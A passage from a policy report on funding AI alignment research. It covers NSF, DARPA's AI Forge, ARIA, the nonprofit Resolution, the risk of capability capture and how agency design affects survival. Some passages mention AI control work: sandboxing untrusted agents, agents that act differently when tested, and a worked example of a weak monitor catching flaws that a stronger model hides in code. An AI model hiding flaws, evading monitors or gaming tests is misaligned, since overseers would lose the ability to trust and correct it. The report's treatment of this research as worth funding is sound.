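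The founders considered joining an AI company but decided against it. They wanted to be free to warn the public if they found only obstacles, and they believed that company safety teams had settled on too few approaches. They did not explain why they couldn't do the same work inside the British government, and they did not criticize the institute. But they hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times more if the early work succeeded, while the whole Alignment Project had about $36 million for 60 teams.

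Resolution later announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, whereas the institute's own Challenge Fund scheduled eight to ten weeks for a grant of at most £200,000.

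Resolution's speed has a drawback, since it started with a single funder. Its founders also acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce and that Resolution may recruit people other groups need. They do not plan to train early-career researchers. A public program could fill that gap, because universities train people through grant-funded research, but it would have to recruit its own senior staff from the same small pool.

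### NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF was early to fund this kind of work, and it relied on philanthropy to do so. In February 2023 it published *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a call for proposals worth $20 million over two fiscal years. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation closely tied to it, were partners in the program. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for it, a quarter of the planned total. Open Philanthropy has since promised Resolution up to 32 times the amount of that grant.

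NSF offered grants of two sizes. Foundation projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and Synergy projects up to $1.5 million over four. It planned at most five of the smaller grants and four of the larger at each deadline. At full size these cost

5 × 0.8 + 4 × 1.5 = $10 million,

which was exactly the yearly budget.

Applicants had to define what "safe" meant for their system, state the conditions under which the definition held, and show how they would test it. NSF would consider the program a success if developers could explain, with rigorous evidence, why their systems were safe in unpredictable settings. NSF excluded research on defending systems against attackers and projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system more accurate at standard tasks.

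The first awards totaled $10.9 million. NSF lists 11 projects, many of them on physical systems such as self-driving cars, home robots and power grids. A University of Virginia team, for example, planned to generate rare but realistic road situations that make driving software fail, then use them to improve it. Only two projects, one at Harvard and one led by UCLA, deal mainly with generative AI. The program's demand for exact definitions of safety probably contributed to this, because it is much easier to state precisely that a car must not hit a pedestrian than that a chatbot must not mislead anyone.

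NSF set a second deadline in January 2024, less than eight months after the first, and has since archived the call. The program's longest projects could run for four years, so some of the research may still be under way.

### AI Forge

NSF is now a partner in AI Forge, a program with a military purpose. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a program on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks), to be led by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. DARPA and NSF developed AI Forge in response, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025.

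DARPA's case for its AI Forge program resembles the general economic case for public funding. The program's guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), argues that companies neglect problems specific to national security because solving them brings no quick commercial return. Military systems have to work in life-or-death situations, pass strict certification and connect safely to old equipment. DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that reliably carry out what people intend, which is close to the usual meaning of alignment.

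Its research questions also overlap with those of the Alignment Project. One set concerns secure "sandboxes", closed environments that limit what an AI agent can do. Researchers must assume that the agent may not be trustworthy. Since checking every action would make the agent too slow, DARPA suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions, while monitors review the rest afterward or by sampling. Another set concerns testing, because a capable agent may notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

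But DARPA also hopes that AI Forge's research will speed up the use of AI by industry and federal agencies. That gives the program's managers a reason to prefer work that makes a system acceptable for deployment over work that might show it should not be deployed. The program's two aims can coincide, since a commander has good reason to reject an unreliable system. They are most likely to conflict when research finds a problem that nobody knows how to fix.

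Companies also helped set the agenda. DARPA chose the first 15 topics after a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. The companies know their systems best, and their involvement should make them more willing to use the results. But they had little reason to suggest research that could embarrass them. DARPA plans to revise the topics every six months.

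Only US universities and military academies can apply to AI Forge, and each can submit one proposal per cycle. *About AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, the company that operates the program's website, describes the selection process. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, collects the proposals and sends them to a governing council. The council invites some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners, who sign subcontracts with Riverside. Projects last 12 months and end with a demonstration to the council. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20 percent of their time on the project.

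DARPA's awards per project are larger than Britain's. DARPA told universities to expect $750,000 to $3 million or more for up to a year's work, though the first cycle had a cap of $1.5 million. Cloud computing comes on top, so a team does not have to pay for it out of the award. DARPA has not published a total budget. One project at the $1.5 million cap for each of the 15 original topics would cost $22.5 million, but DARPA expected to make only "several" awards at a time.

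DARPA's AI Forge is at an early stage. DARPA announced it on June 1, 2026, and received nearly 130 responses from universities within weeks. The first cycle has closed, but in autumn 2026 GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine topics for the second cycle, down from 15. They include a new theme, AI assurance, which concerns whether people can justify continuing to trust a system as conditions change. Another new topic is how to control AI systems that carry out research and development on their own.

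Frequent revision helps in a field that changes this fast, but it suits some research badly. A team that needs three years to work out a theory cannot be sure that its subject will still be on the list after the first year. NSF's earlier program would have given the team up to four years.

### Safeguarded AI

Britain's other program, Safeguarded AI, belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government created to fund high-risk research in the style of DARPA. The program set out to obtain mathematical proof that an AI system would behave safely. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the program's theory teams are designing a formal language in which people, and later AI systems, can write a "world model" of how the surroundings behave, a specification of what must or must not happen, and a proof certificate. The certificate is an argument, easy for a computer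 to check, that a given controller meets the specification in that world model.

If an AI system controlled part of an electricity grid, the world model would describe how power flows and demand varies, and the specification might require that no line ever overloads. Even if the AI were too complex for anyone to understand, engineers would need to check only the certificate. The weak point is the world model. If it leaves out a kind of storm that brings down lines, the grid can fail even though the proof is valid.

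ARIA has since changed the program's emphasis. The theory teams were preparing to verify AI systems, but ARIA now describes the goal as using large numbers of AI agents to model and verify critical computer and physical systems, such as software that runs essential services. Its open call is for cybersecurity. This work could make society safer from cyberattacks, including those carried out with AI, but it does less to establish whether the AI agents themselves do what people intend.

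At least seven of the theory projects are marked as closed, including one on the learning theory of AI safety led by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy. At least 11 others remain active. The closures may only mean that the grants ended as planned, so they are weaker evidence of a change of direction than the new goal and the open call. ARIA announced both publicly, so the change was deliberate.

### Public, philanthropic and company money

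The four public programs differ more in how long they last than in what they study. Resolution is included for comparison.

| Program | Money | Time span | Rounds | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF) | $20m planned | Fiscal 2023–2024; projects up to 4 years | 2 deadlines | Call archived |
| Alignment Project (UK) | £27m (about $36m) | Launched July 2025 | 1 | Closed; similar program unlikely in 2026 |
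| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59m (about $78m) | Continuing | Rolling | Open for cybersecurity |
| AI Forge (DARPA, NSF, CAISI) | No total published; up to $1.5m per project in the first cycle | Launched June 2026; projects of 12 months | 1 closed | Second-cycle topics published |
| Resolution (nonprofit) | $108m, plus up to $52m | Launched 2026 | Single grant | Hiring |

The three public programs with published totals add up to about $134 million. Governments spent less than that, because the total includes $5 million from Open Philanthropy and contributions from companies and charities to the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is larger than $134 million if the conditional part is paid in full, and smaller if only the base is paid. One private funder has therefore committed to a single organization roughly what two governments put into three programs. Resolution will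 keep most of the money for its own staff and computing, with a small budget for grants to others, while the public programs spread theirs across many universities.

Company spending on alignment is harder to measure because most of it pays for the companies' own staff and computing, and they rarely separate it from other research. Their contributions to public programs are easier to see, and alignment does not get the most. *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources, which may include computing and access to models as well as cash, for a new British biosecurity laboratory. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million.

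## Keeping the money on alignment rather than on more capable AI

Capability capture, when alignment money ends up paying mainly for more capable AI, can happen in three ways. Some research improves both safety and performance, and the performance gains may arrive sooner and attract the next grant. Some researchers relabel their existing work to suit a new fund. A program's host agency, or a company that helps fund it, can also steer the topics toward its own interests. All three can happen without a change to the program's official mission, so outsiders can easily miss them.

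### Reactor safety at the Atomic Energy Commission

Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Its reactor development division, whose main job was to produce better reactors, also ran the safety research. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024), a chapter of the laboratory's history, the staff who reviewed power plants for licensing had no research budget of their own.

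By the mid-1960s utilities were ordering plants much larger than any the AEC had tested. If a cooling pipe broke in one of them, the fuel could melt and perhaps break through the containment building. Emergency cooling systems were supposed to prevent this, but nobody had tried one in a real accident. In 1966 the AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety drafted a letter calling for vigorous research on the problem. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history, the commissioners persuaded the committee to withhold the letter because they feared it would alarm the public and harm the industry. They instead appointed a 12-member task force, with half its members from industry. Its 1967 report nonetheless acknowledged that containment might fail. The AEC published the report with a press release that left out the findings.

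The White House budget office then refused the large increases the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted for safety research. The agency's top civilian priority was the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses. Milton Shaw, who ran the reactor division, paid for breeder safety research by cutting research on light-water reactors, the type that utilities were building. Annual spending on light-water safety fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. Breeder safety received $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 and $7 million in fiscal 1970. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission history concludes that even strong protests from the regulatory staff would have been futile, because the commissioners supported this division of the money.

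Shaw had moved this money from safety research on the reactors that people would soon live near to safety research on the reactors that the AEC wanted to develop. Because all of it still went to safety research, an audit of project titles would have found nothing wrong. Some people at the Idaho test site suspected that Shaw was also taking money from their largest safety experiment to support breeder development itself, but the official history documents only the shift within safety research.

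The Idaho experiment, the Loss-of-Fluid Test, was meant to break a cooling pipe in a small working reactor. The laboratory expected to run it in the winter of 1968, but by early 1970 the AEC expected to run it in late 1974. Tight budgets were one cause of the delay, but the AEC had also redesigned the experiment, the contractor had managed it badly, and Shaw had insisted that a reactor built for accident tests meet strict quality standards. The Idaho history puts more of the blame on Shaw, while the official history puts more on the contractor.

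Reactor manufacturers did not fill the gap. They maintained that their designs were already safe and that the AEC should pay to answer the questions it had raised. Between November 1970 and March 1971, researchers in Idaho did the kind of research that the manufacturers had dismissed as unnecessary and the AEC had given low priority. They simulated accidents in a small model reactor heated by electricity, and after some of them, steam pressure kept all of the emergency water from reaching the core. The AEC responded with stricter licensing requirements that took effect at once.

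Congress finally separated the two functions with the Energy Reorganization Act. According to Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*, President Ford signed it on October 11, 1974, and the two successor agencies opened the following January. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over development and received RANN's solar program. Besides improving safety, the bill was meant to bring scattered energy research together, according to a Senate report held by the Ford Library Museum.

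### Strategic Computing and genome ethics

In the AEC case, the host agency's priorities decided where the money went. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative (1983–1993) is a better example of work that serves two purposes. DARPA wanted machine intelligence for the military and planned three demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle management system for the Navy. It expected these projects to show which advances in software and hardware the military needed.

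The AI software proved harder to build than DARPA had hoped. By the late 1980s its managers were putting more emphasis on parallel computers, which divide a calculation among many processors, and the remaining work became part of a government-wide effort in high-performance computing. Faster computers had always been part of the plan, so the managers could change direction without openly giving up the original goal. They may have made the right choice, because the computers improved steadily while the AI of the time often disappointed. Managers of an alignment program face a similar temptation, because the program also needs computing power and training methods, and progress on those is easier to measure than progress on making a system trustworthy.

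The Human Genome Project protected its ethics money more successfully. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy reserved a small share of their genome budgets, at first about 3 percent, for research on the project's ethical, legal and social effects. In 1993 Congress required NIH to reserve at least 5 percent. The money went where Congress intended, partly because a laboratory could not present DNA sequencing as legal scholarship. An AI laboratory can much more easily present a new training method as alignment research, since the same people often do alignment and capabilities work with the same tools.

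Critics of the genome set-aside complained that it had too little influence on policy. It supported extensive scholarship on subjects such as genetic privacy, but no office had both the job and the authority to turn the findings into rules. Congress did not ban genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment until 2008, five years after the project ended. A reserved budget would therefore help an alignment program only if the program could also define alignment and get its results used.

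### How far safety tests track capability

One way to separate alignment from capabilities is to measure both. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tried this with the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers used to report progress on safety. The paper defined safetywashing as presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They first gave each model a capability score based on 12 general benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. For model *i*, with normalized results B on each benchmark *j*,

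score(i) = w₁B(i,1) + w₂B(i,2) + … + w₁₂B(i,12).

The weights w come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of results on which the models differ most. The resulting capability score explained about 71 percent of the variation among the study's 26 chat models. The researchers scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

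| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions used in oversight research | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Stating confidence accurately | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
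| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

The general benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, and the top four safety tests correlated at least that strongly with general capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were open to safetywashing, since a developer could raise those scores by training a larger model. The negative correlations came from problems that grew worse in more capable models, so ordinary progress in capability was unlikely to solve them.

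A small change in a measure can make a large difference. The Brier score, a common test of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy. It adds two quantities:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy),

averaged over the model's answers, with lower scores being better. Suppose one model is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. Its confidence is perfect, but it scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another is 90 percent confident and right 95 percent of the time. Its confidence is slightly off, yet it gets a much better score of 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05. Only the first term measures what the test is supposed to measure, and that term alone had a correlation of 0.20.

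The study drew useful criticism in the online discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary published by the same team. One reader noted that newer models are usually more capable and have also had more safety training, so a correlation may reflect the history of the industry rather than a flaw in the benchmark. The reader added that choosing different models could change the result. A member of the team agreed that correlations depend on the models chosen and do not show causation, but defended them as a starting point for deciding which safety problems will persist. The summary predicted that correlations would change as models improved.

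Later work confirms that the results depend on the choice of models and tests. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers over long tasks, found that more capable agents were generally safer. But the strongest results came from companies' proprietary models, which may have had more safety training. The main safety measure also left out tasks that the agents failed to carry out.

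Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety tests for agents on up to 22 models. They found that the link to capability could appear or disappear with the scoring method. R-Judge, for example, gives a model records of what an agent did and asks whether each one was safe. A common way to score it is F1, which combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how many of its warnings are correct. If a share p of the records is unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time gets

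F1 = 2p / (1 + p) = 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69.

This beat five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones better than chance. Models' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard knowledge test when safe and unsafe records were weighted equally, but 0.16 when only the safe records counted. The choice of models also mattered. There appeared to be a trade-off between R-Judge and another safety test across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

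One result did hold after Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks. Both measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so their agreement supports a claim about that behavior but doesn't establish that a model is safe in general.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, compares 56 benchmarks across 53 models. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior often tracked scores on capability tests more closely than they tracked scores on other tests of the same trait. For example, one well-known bias test asks which of two people is strong when the passage doesn't say. A prejudiced model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons poorly, and accuracy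 on this test tracked reasoning scores more closely than it tracked scores on other bias tests. Benchmarks with the same scoring format also tended to agree more than benchmarks on the same subject.

These findings rule out a simple cutoff, such as refusing any project whose benchmark correlates above 0.5 with capability, because the correlation will change with the models and the scoring. A better approach is to hold capability constant by having a research team apply its method to one model, compare the result with the original, and report both safety and ordinary performance. Many tests for agents don't yet allow this. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 24 of 40 core benchmarks measured only safety, so an agent could look safe because it was too weak or too cautious to do anything.

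### The optimizer grant

One of the 60 Alignment Project awards shows how difficult it can be to separate alignment research from work on more capable AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training to reduce its errors. Training resembles a ball moving across a landscape whose height represents the amount of error. Most optimizers add friction, so the ball settles in a valley, but researchers can't easily predict which one. *Born-Infeld (BI) for AI* (De Luca and Silverstein, 2022) describes an optimizer without friction. The ball keeps its energy and moves chaotically, but it slows down in the lowest places and spends most of its time there. Because the energy stays constant, mathematicians can calculate the probability of the ball ending up in a given region.

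The argument for calling this alignment starts from the fact that a model might learn the aim its developers intended, or a simpler one that produces the same behavior during training. UK AISI hopes that a predictable optimizer will let developers steer the model toward the intended aim even when it is more complex.

But the grant will also test whether changing the model's attention blocks, which relate different parts of a text to each other, can speed up training and improve performance. Earlier work makes this realistic. *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning* (2023) reported an overall advantage over standard optimizers on small and medium-sized tests. The title of a 2026 paper, *Classical and Quantum Speedups for Non-Convex Optimization via Energy Conserving Descent*, also refers to speedups. Any company that trains large models would want a faster optimizer.

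The safety benefit, unlike the speed benefit, requires finding out which regions of the landscape contain models with the intended aims. The calculations in the earlier papers predict how low the error will be, but two models with equally low error can have different aims. De Luca and Silverstein's 2022 experiments can't show where models with the intended aims are, because they used tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits.

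The award is still defensible. Companies have a strong reason to pay for a faster optimizer and a weaker one to pay for the steering experiments, so public money may fund experiments that would not otherwise happen. The award can't exceed £1 million, less than 4 percent of the fund. The AI Security Institute could reduce the remaining risk by making later payments depend on the steering results, since a team that finds a faster optimizer first will be tempted to spend the rest of its time on the optimizer.

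### Company money

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about 21 percent of the £27 million fund. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the contribution as a $7.5 million grant and says that it increases the number of already vetted projects the fund can support, without influencing how projects are selected. At the average award of about £450,000, the money would cover 12 of the 60 projects.

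This account is OpenAI's own, but the timing supports it. The company had little opportunity to shape the first round because it joined an existing program with a large pool of proposals that experts had already reviewed. The AI Security Institute's published scope also helps keep the money on alignment. It covers ways to reduce the risks from misaligned AI, which leaves less room for general performance work than a call for "trustworthy AI" would.

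Company influence is more likely in later rounds. If one company supplies a fifth of the budget, the institute has to consider how that company will react to the next list of topics. OpenAI has said that companies are better placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that it wants independent teams to pursue theory and exploratory ideas. This division of labor is sensible in many respects, but it would leave companies as the main source of experiments on their own systems. Independent teams need access to those systems to check the companies' findings.

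Other backers have different interests. Amazon and Microsoft sell computing power, and the AI Security Institute offers successful applicants investment from private funders to develop commercial alignment products. Investors need products that someone will buy, and the likely buyers are AI developers. Commercial investment will therefore tend to favor alignment work that companies would have supported anyway.

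The people who oversee a fund can also have ties to its donors. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist on the Alignment Project's advisory board, joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. His holding both positions is not evidence of interference, and a small field can't staff its boards entirely with outsiders. But a public fund should publish each donor's contribution, record which board members stepped aside from which decisions, and accept company money only through a common pool.

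### The danger of too much money

Some alignment researchers oppose large-scale public funding even if it pays for no capabilities work. They argue that politicians can't judge the research and will rely on whoever the field regards as experts. A sudden increase in money attracts people who do work that looks like alignment but solves nothing. Once these people are the majority, they review the proposals, train the newcomers and decide what counts as success. Good researchers then have trouble finding each other. Cancer research can make progress despite a good deal of weak work because clinical trials eventually show which treatments help. Alignment has no equivalent test for the systems that worry people most, which don't exist yet.

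Supporters of public funding reply that the problem comes from the size of the budget and the difficulty of the subject, and that private money would have the same effect. Private funders also often judge proposals on superficial signs. Governments already pay for specialized research that no politician understands. France, for example, funds many permanent posts in mathematics and has produced unusually many leading mathematicians. Skeptics can fairly answer that mathematicians can check a proof, while an alignment paper can contain correct mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems.

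The objection is strongest against a sudden budget of billions and weak against a program as small as the Alignment Project, which left 41 shortlisted proposals unfunded. The argument about missing feedback is harder to answer at any size. A funder can favor research with clear results, such as detecting deliberate errors in a model's work, but it may then neglect problems that nobody can test yet. It makes sense to fund both kinds of research and to increase the budget only as fast as the number of capable reviewers grows. Otherwise each proposal would get less scrutiny, which would make relabeling easier.

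### Three questions for each proposal

A program manager can use three questions to screen proposals for capability capture:

1. **Would a developer pay for this anyway?** The manager should look at what companies already fund and whether the result would make their products cheaper or more attractive.
2. **What does it add to safety beyond capability?** Applicants should name the behavior they expect to change and measure it on the same model before and after, alongside ordinary performance. Theoretical projects should state which safety claim a successful result would support.
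3. **Who controls release?** The manager needs to know who owns the results and who can delay or block publication.

The manager should reject a project that a developer would pay for if it adds no separate safety benefit. If a developer would pay for only part of the work, the public grant should cover the rest.

A university team might propose training a chatbot on better examples so that it follows long instructions more accurately, and plan to report progress on MT-Bench. Every developer wants that improvement, and MT-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.79 with capability in 2024. The team can call the work alignment in good faith, because following instructions is part of doing what people intend. But the team names no failure that would remain in a more capable model, so the manager should reject the proposal, even if the team promises to publish everything.

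The next team wants to use a weak, trusted model to find flaws that a stronger model has hidden in computer code. Developers have some interest in this, but they may stop once the results are good enough for their current products. The safety gain is easy to isolate. Suppose the strong model writes 1,000 programs and hides a flaw in 100 of them. The existing monitor catches 40 of these and wrongly flags 18 of the other 900, a false alarm rate of 2 percent. If the new monitor catches 70 at the same rate, with the same strong model, the improvement comes from the monitoring. Fixing the false alarm rate in advance also means the team can't succeed with a monitor that flags everything. The team will publish its method, so the manager should fund the work, perhaps after asking for a short delay in releasing details that would help a model evade the monitor.

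The last proposal is for interpretability research. The team expects to identify the parts of a model that become active when it deceives a user, and to use the same technique to make the model faster by removing unneeded parts. An AI company will provide access to an advanced model in exchange for the right to approve all publications. The company would gladly pay for the faster model, so the grant should cover only the work on deception. The company's veto is a more serious problem. Because the AEC controlled the publicity, it could issue a press release that hid its task force's findings, and a company would have a similar reason to hold back evidence that its model deceives users. The manager should offer the company a fixed period, such as 60 days, to fix security problems before publication, and refuse the grant if it insists on a veto.

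Applicants will soon learn which answers win funding, so the manager has to ask the questions again halfway through each project, when there are results to compare with the promises. If the team that used a deception project to hide its work on speed has produced only a faster model by then, the remaining money should go to someone else.

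## Choosing the agency that runs the program

A program manager can turn down capability work only if the manager's superiors allow it. The commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission did not, because they wanted new reactors and controlled the research budget. A government that funds alignment research therefore has to find a host agency whose leaders will support the program, and decide how hard it should be for those leaders to change or close it.

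The table compares five possible hosts. Some alignment research is of little use unless researchers can work with frontier models, the most advanced AI systems at a given time.

| Host | Who can redirect or close the program | Hiring | Access to frontier models | Main pull on the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic-science agency, such as NSF | The agency's own leaders, without a new law | Career officials and visiting academics | None of its own; grant recipients arrange theirs | Toward topics that scientists propose |
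| Standards or security institute, such as CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute | Ministers or the White House, usually without a new law | Specialists on government pay | The best of the five, but voluntary | Toward testing and national security |
| New agency modeled on DARPA, such as ARPA-E or ARIA | Its leaders can redirect the program; closing the agency requires the legislature | Outside ordinary civil service rules | Negotiated with each company | Toward technology with eager users |
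| Independent nonprofit with public money | Its board can redirect the program; the government can stop paying | Free to match private salaries | Negotiated with each company | Toward its largest funder |
| International body | Member governments together; each can withdraw its money | Across borders | Depends on the countries where developers are based | Toward work that every member accepts |

### How long US agencies last

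More than half of the agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of 1997, although many scholars used to assume that government agencies almost never close. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, the political scientist David Lewis (2002) counted 426 agencies, of which 251 had ended. That is 59 percent, but the article prints 62 percent. Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed.

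Lewis then estimated the risk that an agency would end in a given year if it had lasted until then, using a Cox proportional hazards model that accounted for wars, unemployment and several other influences. The risk was about 67 percent higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the White House. Agencies created by statute faced about half the risk of those created by executive action.

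Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, asked whether agencies last longer if the president has less control over them. The sample was nearly the same, with 423 agencies and 250 endings. This time Lewis modeled the logarithm of an agency's life in years, T:

ln T = 2.26 + 0.49S + 1.41B + 0.43F + 1.16P + other terms + 1.39ε.

S, B, F and P each equal 1 if the agency has the corresponding feature in the table below and 0 if not, and ε is random variation. Each feature multiplies an agency's typical life by e raised to the power of its coefficient.

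| Feature | Multiplies typical life by | Share of agencies |
|---|---|---|
| S: created by statute | 1.6 | 42% |
| B: exempt from normal White House budget review | 4.1 | 9% |
| F: leaders serve fixed terms | 1.5 | 14% |
| P: law requires a balance of parties among leaders | 3.2 | 5% |

The chance of lasting 15 years is

1 − Φ((ln 15 − m) / 1.39),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and m is the sum of the terms that apply. For a permanent agency with none of the features, m is 2.26 and the chance is 37 percent. For the same agency created by statute, m is 2.75 and the chance is 51 percent.

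Some of the estimates are less reliable than others. The fixed-term result is weak, and only 23 agencies had a party-balance rule. Lewis also found a very large effect for agencies that presidents could not reorganize, but only one of those agencies had ended, too few to measure the effect well. Agencies run by boards or commissions lasted only half as long as others unless they also had protections such as fixed terms.

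Lewis gives two reasons why insulation from the president might lengthen an agency's life. It can make the agency harder to close, because a president cannot repeal a statute alone. It can also keep the agency's policies closer to what Congress wants, which gives Congress less reason to close it. Fixed terms and party balance do little to make an agency harder to close, so their link with longer life favors the second reason. But Lewis had no direct measure of agencies' policies and assumed that insulated agencies follow Congress more closely. Agencies with strong supporters may also have received more protection at the start, although the model controls for some of the political conditions at each agency's founding.

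### Programs inside agencies

These studies cannot show how long a program inside an agency lasts. Lewis left out research and educational bodies, multilateral bodies, quasi-official bodies such as the US Institute of Peace, and programs and offices too small to appear in the government's official manual. Most alignment programs would fall into one of these groups.

A durable agency may still have short-lived programs. Congress created NSF by statute and gave its director a six-year term, two of the features that Lewis linked with long life, and the agency has existed since 1950. Its RANN program, which clashed with the agency's preference for research proposed by scientists, lasted only about seven years. NSF's leaders could replace RANN by reorganizing their own directorates, while closing NSF would have required an act of Congress.

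The studies do support the more limited inference that a program is safer when people outside the host agency must agree to close it. Naming the program in a statute meets this condition because Congress would have to change the law, whereas a new agency director can withdraw a predecessor's memo.

Too much insulation can also hurt a small agency. In *The Independent Agency Myth*, Devins and Lewis (2023) call the smaller independent agencies the "orphans" of an overburdened government and recommend moving them into the executive branch, where they would benefit from White House initiatives, budget review and Justice Department lawyers. They do not recommend this for the major independent agencies, because a move might not improve them. An alignment agency with a few dozen staff would be more like the orphans than like a large regulator. It would need allies in government to obtain computing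 power or persuade an AI company to share a model.

### ARPA-E and Congress

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) is a small agency with a powerful parent, the Department of Energy, and its director reports to the energy secretary. According to a 2017 opinion article in The Washington Times, Congress authorized it in 2007, on the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, to do for energy what DARPA does for defense. ARPA-E received its first money in 2009 and funds early technologies that are too risky for private investors. The law lets the director hire technical staff outside ordinary civil service rules.

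Support in Congress varied. For fiscal 2012 the Obama administration asked for $550 million, and a House spending bill offered $100 million, according to the American Institute of Physics report *High Praise, Low Number* (2011). The House figure was 44 percent below the agency's budget for the previous year, and the committee gave no reason for the cut.

The Trump administration first tried to close the agency in 2017. The campaign group NRDC's *Despite Trump's Threat to Eliminate, ARPA-E is a Success* notes that Congress responded to the first attempt by adding $15 million to ARPA-E's fiscal 2017 budget. The attempts continued:

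| Fiscal year | White House proposal | Response in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cut funding by almost 95 percent and close the agency in 2019 | A House draft bill provided nothing, but senators resisted; the agency stayed open |
| 2019 | Provide no funding | 84 members from both parties asked for continued funding; the agency stayed open |
| 2021 | Close the agency and cancel $332 million it had not yet committed | The agency stayed open |
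| 2026 | Cut funding from $460 million to $200 million | About $350 million |

The 2017 disagreement was among Republicans, who held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. *Standoff Looms Between House and Senate over DOE R&D Funding* (Thomas, 2017) describes House appropriators offering the agency no money while key senators objected. Lewis's model predicts about twice the usual risk during such periods of one-party government.

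The White House budget office argued that ARPA-E duplicated applied energy research elsewhere in the Department of Energy. *Purse Power Protects Clean Energy Priorities*, from the US Chamber of Commerce's Global Energy Institute, reports and disputes this argument. Rick Perry, then energy secretary, regularly praised the agency even though the administration wanted to close it. A new alignment agency would face the same complaint about duplication from its first day, because DARPA, NSF and CAISI already run AI Forge together.

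ARPA-E's statute helped because the White House could not close the agency without persuading Congress, but it did not guarantee funding. The agency's funding authorization expired in fiscal 2013, and Congress kept appropriating money anyway (Congressional Research Service, 2015). In fiscal 2026, Congress cut the budget by $110 million, or 24 percent, according to *ARPA-E Survives Proposed 57% Cut but Loses $110M in Energy Research Funding* (Almeida, 2026). The 2021 proposal also shows the danger of spending slowly, since the easiest money for a hostile administration to reclaim is money the agency has not committed to a recipient.

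ARPA-E also had businesses, universities and environmental groups lobbying for it, and they could point to results. Time named two companies, one in energy storage and one in solar manufacturing, that had received ARPA-E money and gone on to sell their technology. Alignment research has fewer natural allies because much of it is a public good. AI developers would be the most obvious allies, but a program that relied on them for political support would be under pressure to fund what they want. Copying ARPA-E's statute would therefore give an alignment agency only part of what kept ARPA-E open.

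### ARIA's ten-year protection

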